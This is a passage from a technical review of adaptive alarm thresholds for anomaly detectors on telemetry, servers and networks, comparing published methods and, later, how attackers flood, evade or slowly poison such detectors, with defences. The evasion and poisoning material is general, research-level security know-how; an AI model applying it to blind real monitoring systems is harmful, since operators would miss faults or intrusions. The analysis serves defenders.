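Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.099, and each reading without an alarm lowers it by 0.001. The rises and falls cancel when 1% of readings trigger alarms.

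Adding up the updates over $T$ readings gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t-0.01=\frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{0.1\,T}.$$

If the threshold is 2 units higher after 10,000 readings, the average alarm rate over those readings is therefore 1.2%. The identity holds for any scores in any order, so it does not require exchangeability. As long as the scores stay within a limited range, so does the threshold, and the long-run alarm rate approaches 1%. But that 1% includes real alarms as well as false ones. If 3% of readings came from failing machines, the rule would eventually leave at least two thirds of those readings unflagged.

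If a perturbation raises every score by 2 units, the threshold needs at least 20 alarms to catch up, because 20 alarms raise it by 1.98. Those alarms come in quick succession only if almost every reading exceeds the old threshold. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the false positive rate starts at 37% and falls as the threshold rises. The rate drops below 7% after about 85 readings and reaches 2.3% after about 270, which takes almost a day on one server.

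After the perturbation ends, the threshold takes 2,000 quiet readings (readings without an alarm), or about a week, to come back down. It falls slowly because the target alarm rate is only 1%, so each alarm raises the threshold as much as 99 quiet readings lower it. Any alarm during the return therefore adds another 99 readings. In the data centre example, the clean threshold catches 90% of anomalies, while the raised threshold catches 24% at the start of that week and about 60% on average over the week.

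### Nonparametric dynamic thresholding

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) presents a threshold for measurements from two NASA missions, the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover on Mars. A recurrent neural network predicts each measurement one step ahead, and the detector smooths the prediction errors to reduce the effect of brief spikes. It then takes the last 2,100 errors, which cover 35 hours, and tries thresholds from 2.5 to 10 standard deviations above their mean.

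For each candidate, the method removes all the errors above it and measures how much the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rest fall. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$\frac{\Delta\mu/\mu+\Delta\sigma/\sigma}{n_a+n_s^2},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of errors removed and $n_s$ the number of separate runs they form. Twenty high errors in a row make the denominator 21, while the same 20 errors scattered singly make it 420. The method therefore assumes that anomalies are few, extreme and bunched together.

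A pruning step then lists the peak errors of the flagged runs from highest to lowest, adds the highest unflagged error at the end, and calculates the percentage drop from each value to the next. In one example, the peaks are 0.01396 and 0.01072, the highest unflagged error is 0.00994, and the smallest drop that counts is 10%. The first drop is 23%, so the run with the highest peak remains an anomaly. The second drop is 7%, so the other run is reclassified as normal.

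On 105 known anomalies, with the smallest drop set at 13%, pruning raised precision from 48.9% to 87.5% and lowered the true positive rate from 84.8% to 80.0%. False alarms fell from about 93 to 12, while five more anomalies were missed. A threshold based on a Gaussian fitted to the same number of past errors reached the same precision but caught 66.7% of the anomalies.

These results cover only about five days around each known anomaly, and Hundman and colleagues call the precision overly optimistic. In a trial on more than 700 SMAP channels, false positives remained a major obstacle, because even a couple of wasted investigations could discourage engineers from using the system. To limit false positives, the team set a minimum anomaly severity for channels that raised alarms too often, based partly on alarms that engineers had marked as false.

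An adaptive threshold still misses at least part of a long fault. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most $1/(1+2.5^2)$, or 13.8%, of any set of errors can lie at least 2.5 standard deviations above its mean. Once a steady fault fills more than 290 of the 2,100 minutes, even the lowest candidate threshold is too high to flag all of it, however large the errors are.

### Streaming peaks-over-threshold

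SPOT, short for streaming peaks-over-threshold, repeatedly refits the peaks-over-threshold model described earlier. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, begin with about 1,000 scores, from which they calculate the starting level $u$ and the threshold $\tau$. Each later score then has one of three effects:

- A score above $\tau$ sets off an alarm and changes nothing else.
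- A score between $u$ and $\tau$ joins the stored excesses, and the method refits the tail and recalculates $\tau$.
- A score below $u$ only adds one to the count of scores.

SPOT assumes that the scores are independent and that their distribution never changes, so its updates refine the threshold rather than track drift. Because the method keeps every excess, each new one changes the fit less as the stream grows. Leaving out flagged scores also makes the fitted tail slightly too short. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, with $u$ at the 98th percentile, about one in 20 normal excesses lies above the threshold and is left out.

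DSPOT, the version of SPOT for drifting data, subtracts a moving average of the last $d$ unflagged scores and applies SPOT to the difference. It assumes that the local average moves while the spread and tail around it stay the same. A gradual rise in the scores therefore raises the threshold too. After a sudden jump past the threshold, DSPOT flags every score and leaves it out of the average, so the alarms continue for as long as the scores stay high.

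Both ideas remain in use. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) fits the threshold to the first part of the sequence, then runs SPOT on its scores. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) refits the tail for each window of data, using the highest 2% of its calibration scores. The fit requires at least 30 scores in that 2%, and so at least 1,500 in total. With fewer, the method uses the 99th percentile instead.

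The spacecraft method also limits how fast the threshold changes. The threshold moves only 5% of the way to each new estimate and may not change by more than 5% of its current value per window. This cap matters only when the new estimate is more than double the old threshold, because otherwise the change is already within 5%. After a lasting change, the threshold covers half the distance to its new level in about 14 windows and 90% in about 45.

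### How quickly each rule absorbs a fault

The table shows one server's scores during a fault that raises them all by ten standard deviations for a day. The server reports every five minutes, and the normal scores are Gaussian and independent.

| Update rule | Alarms during the 288 faulty readings | Time for the threshold to return after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean plus 3 deviations, $\lambda=0.1$ | a few | about 5 hours |
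| Rolling 99th percentile of 1,000 scores | about 46 | 3.4 days |
| Step of 0.1 after each alarm | about 100 | about a month |
| SPOT or DSPOT | 288 | none needed |

The numbers would be the same if a harmless sensor error had raised the scores. The running mean would then look best, because it ends the false alarms almost at once, while SPOT would keep sending the operator false alarms all day. A rule that uses only the scores cannot end false alarms quickly and keep real ones going when the scores are the same in both cases.

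### Gated updates

An update gate limits which scores may move the threshold. Jensen and colleagues add one to the running mean and deviation, and keep a separate pair for each known load or speed of a machine. A reading sets off an alarm if

$$s_t>\mu_{t-1}+k_{\text{alarm}}\,\sigma_{t-1},$$

and it updates the mean and deviation only if

$$s_t\le\mu_{t-1}+k_{\text{update}}\,\sigma_{t-1}.$$

The update setting is never higher than the alarm setting, so a reading that sets off an alarm cannot raise the threshold. A reading between the two limits neither sets off an alarm nor raises the threshold. The alarm check also comes before the update, so a reading cannot affect the threshold it is checked against.

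In the published experiments, the alarm setting was 3 or 3.5 for familiar conditions and between 4 and 7 for new ones. The update setting ranged from 0.1 to 2, and the update speed was 0.05 or 0.1. For a new condition, the mean and deviation start from healthy validation data. The method therefore assumes that someone records the operating condition and that a machine that was healthy just before a load change is still healthy just after it.

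The next table shows the results. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and true positive rates.

| Machine | Conditions left out of training | True positive rate | F1 | F1 from flagging everything | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction motor, one broken rotor bar | None | 97% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Induction motor, one broken rotor bar | Three of five loads | 92% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 6% |
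| Rotating machine | None | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 30% |
| Rotating machine | Two of three loads | 99.7% | 0.97 | 0.95 | about 60% |
| Brushless motor | Five of 14 speeds | 95% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 16% |

The F1 scores look excellent partly because faulty windows far outnumber healthy ones in most of these test sets. The worst case on the rotating machine was a load of 2 newton-metres that was missing from training, where the adaptive threshold wrongly flagged about 89% of healthy windows even though the AUROC within that load was 0.97. If the healthy and faulty scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a well-placed threshold would have caught about 86% of the faults at a 5% false positive rate.

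The gate probably kept the threshold from recovering. Every healthy window that set off an alarm was also above the gate, so at most 11% of the healthy windows at that load could have updated the threshold. As with DSPOT, a large enough harmless change stops the threshold from adapting.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that adapting the threshold to each condition works much better than a static threshold. They publish no results for a fixed threshold, but their results for the brushless motor support the conclusion indirectly. If a fixed threshold had matched the adaptive one, catching 95% of the faulty windows while flagging 16% of the healthy ones, it would have put at least $0.95\times0.84$, or about 80%, of all pairs of faulty and healthy windows in the right order. The combined AUROC would then have been at least about 0.80. It was 0.68, so no fixed threshold on the same scores could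 have matched the adaptive one. The same argument is inconclusive for the other two machines.

The gate also biases the estimates because it admits low scores and rejects high ones. With Gaussian scores and an update setting of 1.5, the running mean settles about 0.4 standard deviations below the true mean, and the running standard deviation settles at about 0.73 times its true value. An alarm setting of 3.5 then puts the threshold only 2.1 true standard deviations above the true mean, so the false positive rate is roughly 2% instead of 0.02%. At an update setting of 0.1, the running mean and deviation of Gaussian scores would keep falling until almost nothing passed the gate. This may have contributed to the high false positive rates in the table. Engineers can measure the effect by running the complete rule on a long recording of normal data.

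A gate does not stop the threshold from adapting to a very slow fault. With the same settings and an update speed of 0.1, a fault that raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations per reading soon outpaces the running mean and sets off alarms almost continuously within a few dozen readings. At 0.001 standard deviations per reading, the running mean follows the score closely and the alarm rate hardly changes. After 10,000 readings, about five weeks on a server that reports every five minutes, the average score has risen by ten standard deviations with few extra alarms. The published tests did not cover this case because their faults were fully present from the start. Even a version that mixed healthy and faulty windows began each load with healthy data. An attacker can also use slow changes to steer the threshold, which Zohrevand and Glässer describe as a form of masking.

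The settings are also difficult to choose. Jensen and colleagues selected them by F1 score on validation data, which requires labelled faults. Without labelled faults, an engineer would have to choose four numbers by judgement or from tests with simulated faults.

### Separate thresholds for segments of a series

*Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) divides a series into stretches with similar behaviour and gives each its own limits. It divides the series either by choosing the split that makes the values on each side closest to their own average, or by grouping short windows by their mean, standard deviation, median and skewness. A related method combines limits from the last 50, 100 and 500 steps instead of using segments, giving more weight to the long window when the scores are stable and to the short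 one when they vary.

The limits lie 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean score, or 1.8 at the 99% confidence setting. Li and Gautam describe them as confidence sequences that control the false alarm rate, but a fixed multiple of the standard deviation does not guarantee this. If the scores were Gaussian, the limits would flag 13% of normal inputs at 1.5 standard deviations and 7% at 1.8.

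The counts below come from a test on sensor recordings from wafer manufacturing, with 143 defective and 1,620 normal cases. The segmented method used the best-split rule to divide the series.

| Threshold | Defects caught | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 99th percentile | 6 | 12 | 0.7% | 33% |
| Segmented, 99% setting | 30 | 104 | 6.4% | 22% |
| Segmented, 95% setting | 43 | 183 | 11.3% | 19% |
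| Three windows, 99% setting | 30 | 81 | 5.0% | 27% |
| Three windows, 95% setting | 40 | 149 | 9.2% | 21% |

The adaptive methods caught five to seven times as many defects as the fixed 99th-percentile threshold, and F1 roughly tripled. But they also raised seven to fifteen times as many false alarms, so much of the gain may come from a lower threshold rather than from adaptation. Comparing them with a fixed threshold at the 94th or 95th percentile would have separated the two effects. Li and Gautam also report better results than rolling percentiles, but the fixed 99th percentile is the only baseline in their tables.

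Results varied on other data. On SMD, the segmented method at the 99% setting raised precision by 40% and found about ten times as many anomalies as the fixed threshold. On a series of processor loads, the version that groups windows lowered precision by 54% and the true positive rate by 8%.

Segmentation, like a short window, can make a lasting fault look normal. The best-split rule would divide the series at a sudden, permanent rise, and the faulty readings would then be compared with their own segment's mean. Li and Gautam's optional filter, which also requires a score to pass a percentile of the whole series, cannot restore the alarms this suppresses because it only removes alarms.

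### Updating the model instead of the threshold

After a ranking failure, a new threshold is not enough. Updating the model might help, because it changes the scores themselves. Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, combine two updates. The first tracks the average level of each measurement,

$$m_t=\gamma m_{t-w}+(1-\gamma)\bar x_t,$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the mean of the latest window of $w$ readings and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the level moves. The model subtracts this level, reconstructs what remains and adds the level back. The second update adjusts the network's weights to reconstruct recent readings better, using only those that the detector has not flagged.

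The level also includes flagged readings, so that it can follow a new normal state that sets off alarms at first. As a result, a fault that permanently changes the level becomes part of the trend. The gate on the second update protects only the weights.

On the SWaT water-treatment data, the two updates raised a simple autoencoder's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.892 and its F1 from 0.765 to 0.784. On the WADI water-distribution data, the AUROC rose from 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.624, but the F1 rose only from 0.131 to 0.148. The thresholds used for these F1 scores depended on the test scores. For the USAD detector on WADI, the best threshold was 585.845, while the highest score in the training data was 0.225. A threshold set from the training scores would have been at least 2,600 times too low.

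Kim and colleagues also report F1 with point adjustment, which is more lenient. Alves, Pinho and Gouveia (2026) explain in *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* that point adjustment counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. The adjustment raised one transformer's F1 on SWaT from 0.218 to 0.962, so it can hide large differences between detectors.

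RTTAD, a method for tabular data, shows how much model updates depend on their safeguards. In *When Normality Shifts*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on normal examples, then update it using test examples that it classifies with high confidence as normal or anomalous. The update trains it to reconstruct the supposedly normal examples better and the supposedly anomalous ones worse. It also moves the model's internal representations of the supposedly normal examples towards similar known normal examples, and those of the supposedly anomalous ones away from them.

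Huang and colleagues clustered the normal examples in each of 15 datasets and trained only on part of the largest cluster. The other clusters first appeared at test time, so the test data differed by a change of population rather than a perturbation of the inputs.

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.841 |
| No updates during the test | 0.783 |
| Updates that keep no earlier normal patterns | 0.659 |
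| Updates without the comparison with known normal examples | 0.643 |

Updating the model with both safeguards improved the detector, but updating it with only one of them made the detector much worse than not updating it at all. One source of risk is that the model's own labels can be wrong. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, up to a quarter of the examples it confidently called normal in the first four rounds were anomalies. On handwritten digits, at most 7% of the examples it confidently called anomalous were anomalies.

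These results provide little evidence about false alarms at a fixed threshold. The method finally flags the highest set percentage of test scores, so the user has to choose the number of alarms in advance.

A lighter alternative changes only the scores. In *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) combine each score from an unchanged model with evidence from a second detector. They designed this method for models trained on data that contained anomalies. Huang and colleagues tested it with training data that contained no anomalies but lacked some normal groups, and its average AUROC was 0.747.

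Model updates are also harder to undo than threshold updates. An operator can restore an old threshold by entering one number. But a network that has learned to reproduce a fault gives it a low score, and no threshold can then flag the fault without also flagging many normal inputs. To undo the update, the operator needs a saved copy of the earlier model. Each update may also change the scale of the scores, so the team has to score its calibration set again.

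When a shift leaves the ranking of anomaly scores intact, updating the threshold takes less work and is safer than updating the model. Updating the model is more useful when the AUROC has fallen within each machine or operating condition and the team can check the new model against known anomalies.

### Settings and when to freeze the threshold

With a rolling percentile threshold, a lasting fault sets off alarms for about $\alpha W$ readings before the threshold absorbs it, so a longer window keeps the alarms going longer. If a team needs a full day to respond to a server fault, the nominal rate is 1%, and readings arrive every five minutes, the window must hold about 28,800 readings, or 100 days of data. A harmless perturbation would then also cause false alarms for a day. The window should also cover at least one full cycle of normal activity, such as a week. Otherwise the threshold falls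 every quiet weekend and Monday's ordinary load sets off alarms.

Faster updates shorten both the flood of alarms and the recovery but make the threshold less steady. If the rule that moves the threshold after each alarm uses a step of 1 instead of 0.1, the threshold recovers from a two-unit shift in 200 quiet readings instead of 2,000. But a single false alarm then raises the threshold by almost one standard deviation, and the share of anomalies caught in the data centre falls from 90% to about 61% until the threshold comes back down.

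The gate that decides which scores update the threshold should be high enough for most normal scores to pass, or the estimates behind the threshold will shrink. It also needs a way to recover when the scores jump and none pass. If the gate opened automatically after a fixed time, the threshold would adapt to any fault that lasted longer. It is safer to alert a person when the share of readings that pass falls well below its usual value.

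An upper limit keeps the threshold from rising so high that the detector becomes useless. Engineers can derive the limit from the lowest true positive rate they will accept. If the data centre must catch at least 60% of anomalies, the threshold may not exceed 3.35 standard deviations above the clean mean. A perturbation that raises scores by two standard deviations would still cause a false positive rate of about 9% at this limit, and the team would have to find the cause instead of waiting for the threshold to adapt.

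A lower limit on the threshold matters when a perturbation reduces the scores. If blur or gap-filling lowers them by one standard deviation and the threshold follows, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2% as soon as the perturbation ends. Keeping the threshold at or above its clean value prevents this, but the detector then misses more anomalies while the scores are low.

Operators should freeze the threshold whenever recent scores do not reliably reflect normal behaviour. This applies during any open incident whose cause is unknown, in the hours after a software update or repair, when many readings are missing, and when scores rise on many machines at once, as in the earlier example of the cooling failure. If the cause is harmless and lasting, the team can recalibrate on data it has checked. If it was a real fault, the team should remove the affected scores from the window before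 updates resume.

It also helps to keep the threshold fixed on clean data running in the background and count the readings that fall between it and the adaptive one, since these are the alarms that adaptation has suppressed. If the count rises on one server or on all of them, the operator can see that the adaptive threshold is adjusting to a change in the readings, even when the detector raises no alarms.

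## Deliberate perturbation of fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fault alters readings independently of the detector, whereas an attacker can choose the change that moves the score most. In the earlier example with 1,000 measurements, random noise raised the score by 2.2 standard deviations, while the upper bound was 14. An attacker who knows the detector can come much closer to that bound with a change of the same size as the noise.

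Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, distinguish attacks that hide anomalies from attacks that cause false alarms, such as sending so much junk data that the operator switches the detector off. Both can work against a fixed threshold. If the threshold is adaptive, the attacker can also shift it, because it depends on recent inputs.

### Floods and evasion at a fixed threshold

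An attacker needs little access to overwhelm the analysts who check alarms. The five analysts in the data centre can handle 480 alerts a day. An attacker who controls the readings of 35 servers, or 1%, and pushes them all above the threshold adds 10,080 false alarms a day. The analysts could then check fewer than one alarm in 20. Grouping alarms by server would reduce the false alarms to 35 incidents, so the attack does most harm when the alarms have no obvious common source.

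Many security teams have no spare capacity to handle a deliberate flood of alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over 51% of them false. If each analyst checked 12 alerts an hour, checking them all would take about 25 analysts on duty every day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates. That share measures the effect of a deliberate flood better than the false positive rate does, because the attacker gains when real alarms go unread.

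An attacker who wants to do harm without raising an alarm has to keep the anomaly score below the threshold. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) models an attacker who can change the values from some of a detector's data sources, within a limit on the total change. The attacker cannot alter the other sources, the model or the threshold, which is set at the 95th percentile of validation scores. The attacker tries to change a later decision as much as possible while barely changing the detector's measurements. Defenders can run the same calculation to decide which sources to verify first.

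*Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much harm an undetected attacker could do to two simulated power grids, first with fixed engineering limits and then with limits learned from normal operation. The learned limits reduced the worst disturbance to frequency and voltage by 15.5% to 55%, but undetected attacks remained possible in every case. The remaining harm depended on how wide the limits were, not on the type of detector that produced them.

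The learned limits were also looser than their 2% target suggests. Haider and colleagues tuned each detector to flag 2% of normal changes, then raised any limit below 1.05 times the largest normal change. The final limits therefore flagged none of the normal changes used to set them. Limits that did flag 2% would have left the simulated attacker less room. Some limits widened during disturbances and tightened afterwards, but the researchers calculated them all from normal runs. The attacker had to stay within the limits and could not change them.

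### Attacking normal and anomalous inputs together

Tests of robust detectors usually attack both normal inputs and anomalies, raising the scores of the former and lowering those of the latter. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector called COBRA this way. COBRA makes artificial anomalies by heavily distorting normal images, then learns to separate them from normal images even when an attack perturbs both. On MVTec AD, the attack could change each pixel by at most 2/255, or two steps on the brightness scale.

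| Detector | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.072 |
| ReContrast | 0.995 | 0.061 |
| ZARND, an earlier robust method | 0.716 | 0.301 |
| COBRA without robust training | 0.952 | 0.058 |
| COBRA | 0.891 | 0.751 |

An AUROC of 0.072 means that an attacked normal image scored above an attacked defect about 93% of the time. COBRA resisted much better, but only against small changes. Its AUROC fell to 0.561 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and to 0.342 at 8/255.

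A few results are odd. For example, on carpet photographs, COBRA's AUROC was 0.607 on clean images and 0.849 under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a well-executed attack should never raise the AUROC. Either the clean figure is wrong or the attack failed to find the most harmful changes, in which case the average AUROC under attack is too high.

The AUROC also doesn't show whether an attack would cause a flood of false alarms. If normal and anomalous scores are Gaussian with equal spread, COBRA's fall in AUROC from 0.891 to 0.751 implies that the two mean scores moved 0.78 standard deviations closer together. The table shows three ways this could happen, all with the same AUROC under attack. It assumes a fixed threshold that flags 1% of clean normal images.

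| Movement of the scores | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 1% | 28% |
| Only normal scores rise | 6% | 28% |
| Only anomalous scores fall | 1% | 9% |
| Each group moves half the distance | 2.7% | 16% |

Mirzaei and colleagues also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. For COBRA on MVTec AD, it rose from 18.5% on clean images to 36.8% under attack. Each figure uses its own threshold, and the one under attack is presumably lower because the attack lowers anomaly scores. At the clean threshold, the detector would therefore have flagged fewer than 36.8% of the attacked normal images but missed more than 5% of the attacked anomalies.

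Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on surveillance video in *FrameShield*. FrameShield trains on normal videos, on videos known to contain an anomaly somewhere, and on normal videos with artificially distorted regions. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5/255, a quarter of the limit in the MVTec AD test. Under this attack, none of the seven other detectors had an AUROC above 0.14 on any dataset.

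| Dataset | All videos, clean | All videos, attacked | Anomalous videos only, clean | Anomalous videos only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 0.971 | 0.813 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.623 | 0.619 |
| TAD | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.509 | 0.300 |
| UCF Crime | 0.802 | 0.787 | 0.601 | 0.534 |
| MSAD | 0.789 | 0.762 | 0.644 | 0.602 |

FrameShield's ranking stayed accurate under attack when measured over all videos. Within anomalous videos, it was much worse at separating anomalous frames from normal ones, except on UCSD Ped2. On the traffic videos in TAD, this within-video ranking was close to chance even before the attack. Much of the overall AUROC therefore comes from detecting which videos contain an anomaly.

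FrameShield flags a short run of frames when its score exceeds 0.5. That threshold doesn't correspond to any chosen false positive rate, and the AUROCs don't show how many normal frames an attack would push above it. Attacking only the normal frames and counting alarms at a fixed threshold would measure the risk of a flood of false alarms.

### Steering a detector that learns from its inputs

When a detector learns from recent data, an attacker can alter that data to hide a later attack. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this with traffic from Abilene, a network with 12 main hubs. The detector learned the normal pattern from one week of traffic and looked for departures from it in the next. With clean training data, it missed 4% of simulated attacks designed to overload part of the network. Extra traffic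 during the training week, averaging 10% on the affected links, raised the miss rate to 24%. When the extra traffic grew by about 5% a week over three weeks, the detector missed half the attacks.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for the same type of detector. They estimated the normal pattern with a method less sensitive to extreme values, which made the detector harder to manipulate.

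Kloft and Laskov calculated how much data an attacker needs. Their detector scores an input by its distance from the average of past inputs, and accepts it if the distance is at most $r$. In one version, each accepted input $x$ moves the average $c$ to

$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c),$$

where $n$ sets the length of the detector's memory. One input can move the average by at most $r/n$, so moving it by $D$ times the radius takes at least $nD$ inputs. If the detector never forgets, $n$ grows with every input and the attacker needs about $n(e^D-1)$. Starting from $n=1{,}000$, a shift of five radii takes 5,000 inputs with a limited memory and about 147,000 with an unlimited one. But a detector that never forgets is also slow to adapt to harmless changes.

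These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the inputs. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$, legitimate inputs pull the average back. The two effects balance on average when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, which gives

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore move the average by about 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. This limit holds when the detector keeps accepting legitimate inputs. If the average moves so far that the detector rejects some of them, those inputs no longer pull the average back, but each rejection is a false positive. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed attacks that must keep the false positive rate below a set level, and confirmed their bounds in tests with real web traffic.

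Steering can cause false alarms as well as hide anomalies. Zohrevand and Glässer describe swamping, in which unusual inputs pull the estimate of normal behaviour towards themselves until ordinary inputs look anomalous. Neural networks that keep training during use raise similar concerns. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied these concerns for autoencoders in industrial control systems in *Can't Boil This Frog*.

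### Slow drift against a fixed baseline

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how quickly a sensor error must grow before a detector flags it. A neural network predicted the next set of readings for each of four simulated walking robots, and the squared prediction error served as the anomaly score. After 300 clean steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings for up to 700 more steps. The error either grew by the same amount at each step or oscillated around zero.

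Three kinds of detector compared the scores with those from the clean period. One tracked their running average and another their variance over 50 steps. The third flagged scores above the 95th or 99th percentile of the clean scores.

Steadily growing errors were almost never detected below a narrow range of drift rates and almost always detected above it. The "threshold" in the paper's title is this critical drift rate, not a limit on the score. The table gives its range for different settings of the running-average detector, and the size the error would reach after 700 steps.

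| Simulated robot | Critical drift rate per step | Error after 700 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

The size of the prediction network made almost no difference to the critical rate. Some drifts harmed the one-legged Hopper before any detector could react. At a rate of 0.05 per step, it fell over after an average of 25 steps, and no detector raised an alarm. Hopper is fragile, though, and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift.

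Hong also reports that no detector flagged the oscillating errors, even at the highest intensity of 0.5, and concludes that such errors are fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring. The evidence does not establish this, because an oscillating error at intensity 0.5 never exceeds 0.5, whereas a steady error accumulates far beyond its intensity per step. In one comparison at an intensity of 0.01, the steady error could reach 7 while the oscillating one stayed within 0.01.

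This difference in size could explain the result for Hopper, but not fully for HalfCheetah or Ant, where sensitive settings detected steady errors smaller than 0.5. Hong's explanation, that positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle, doesn't fit a detector that checks individual squared errors, because squares can't cancel. More likely, the oscillation changes little between one step and the next, so the network's prediction shifts along with the reading. The reported near-zero detection rates also conflict with the results for Walker2d, where detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift.

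None of these detectors updated its baseline once the drift began. The study therefore shows that a fixed limit can miss slow drift for hundreds of steps, but it doesn't test whether an adaptive threshold would follow the drift. A steadily growing error would probably set off a fixed-limit alarm if the run lasted long enough, whereas an adaptive threshold can rise with the error indefinitely, as in the earlier example of a very slow fault that passed an update gate. The drifts were also preset, so the experiments don't show what an attacker could achieve by adjusting the error to the detector.

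### Thresholds that hold to an alert budget

Some thresholds respond to the volume of data, which gives an attacker another way to move them. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) wanted to keep the number of alarms manageable when thousands of detectors score network traffic. Each detector has a probability model of normal traffic and gives every input a p-value, the probability the model assigns to outcomes no more likely than that input. A low p-value means a high anomaly score.

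If inputs follow the model, at most a share $\beta$ of them have a p-value of $\beta$ or less. With $N$ inputs a minute, the expected number of alarms is therefore at most $\beta N$. To allow $r$ alarms a minute when the volume varies, the detector measures the number of inputs $r_k$ in each minute and sets

$$\beta_k=\frac{r}{r_k}.$$

Twice as much data halves the limit on the p-value, which makes the detector stricter about raising an alarm.

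Bridges and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic using 2,492 detectors, which produced about 1.57 million scores over 337 minutes. They aimed for an average of at most one alarm a minute.

| Limit on the p-value | Alarms a minute | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.003, a common choice | about 14 | 7.6% | 73% |
| Fixed at 0.000215, from the average volume | 0.64 | 0.40% | 86% |
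| Adjusted to the volume each minute | 0.43 | 0.21% | 32% |

Both budget-based limits met the target, but adjusting the limit each minute halved the true positive rate and greatly reduced precision. The researchers had added a recording of an attack to ordinary traffic. This nearly doubled the volume during the attack, which made the detector stricter about raising alarms. They call the loss of precision an artefact of how they built the data, but it also illustrates a weakness they acknowledge, that an attacker who can increase the traffic can hide events that would otherwise set off alarms.

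In the data centre, a budget of 500 false alarms a day corresponds to a nominal rate of 0.05%, at which the detector catches 62% of anomalies. With ten times as many inputs, the same budget would correspond to a nominal rate of 0.005%, and the detector would catch 39%.

Bridges and colleagues propose a separate alarm on the data rate. The detector calculates that rate once per interval, so extra traffic cannot increase the number of rates it checks. With one rate a minute and a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, the extra alarm would add between one and two false alarms a day. Backups and other harmless surges would also trigger it.

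The budget doesn't prevent a deliberate flood of alarms, because it holds only while inputs follow the model. If someone sends many high-scoring inputs, each can set off an alarm. A poor model also causes excess alarms. In a test on real office traffic, the researchers expected two alarms from 200 intervals and got more than 60.

*EcoDefender* (2025), a detector for small network gateways, adjusts its threshold to recent scores and an alert budget. This can reduce alarms during a flood, but it lets an attacker move the threshold by influencing the scores.

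### Defences and what they cost

Limiting how fast the threshold can move gives the team time to notice an attack. If the data centre's threshold can move by at most 0.05 standard deviations a day, raising it by one standard deviation takes at least 20 days. The limit also slows recovery from a harmless perturbation. With a nominal rate of 1%, a rise of one standard deviation in all scores initially increases the false positive rate to 9.2%, and the rate averages about 4% over those 20 days.

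Limiting how fast the threshold can change only delays a patient attacker, so the threshold also needs the upper limit described earlier. Restricting each source's share of the updates also helps, since Kloft and Laskov's bound depends on the share the attacker controls. But a threshold based on many sources adapts poorly to a harmless change in just one of them.

A fixed threshold running in the background, as described earlier, detects slow changes better if it checks average scores. Suppose the data centre also checks each server's average score over the past day, and that one day's correlated readings carry as much information as 12 independent ones. A threshold with a nominal rate of 0.1% is then 0.89 standard deviations above the clean mean. A fault that raises scores by 0.001 standard deviations per reading would typically push the average above that threshold within about four days.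 Checking each server once a day would add three or four false alarms a day in total, plus alarms for any harmless lasting change. The check could still miss scores that rise and fall around their usual average.

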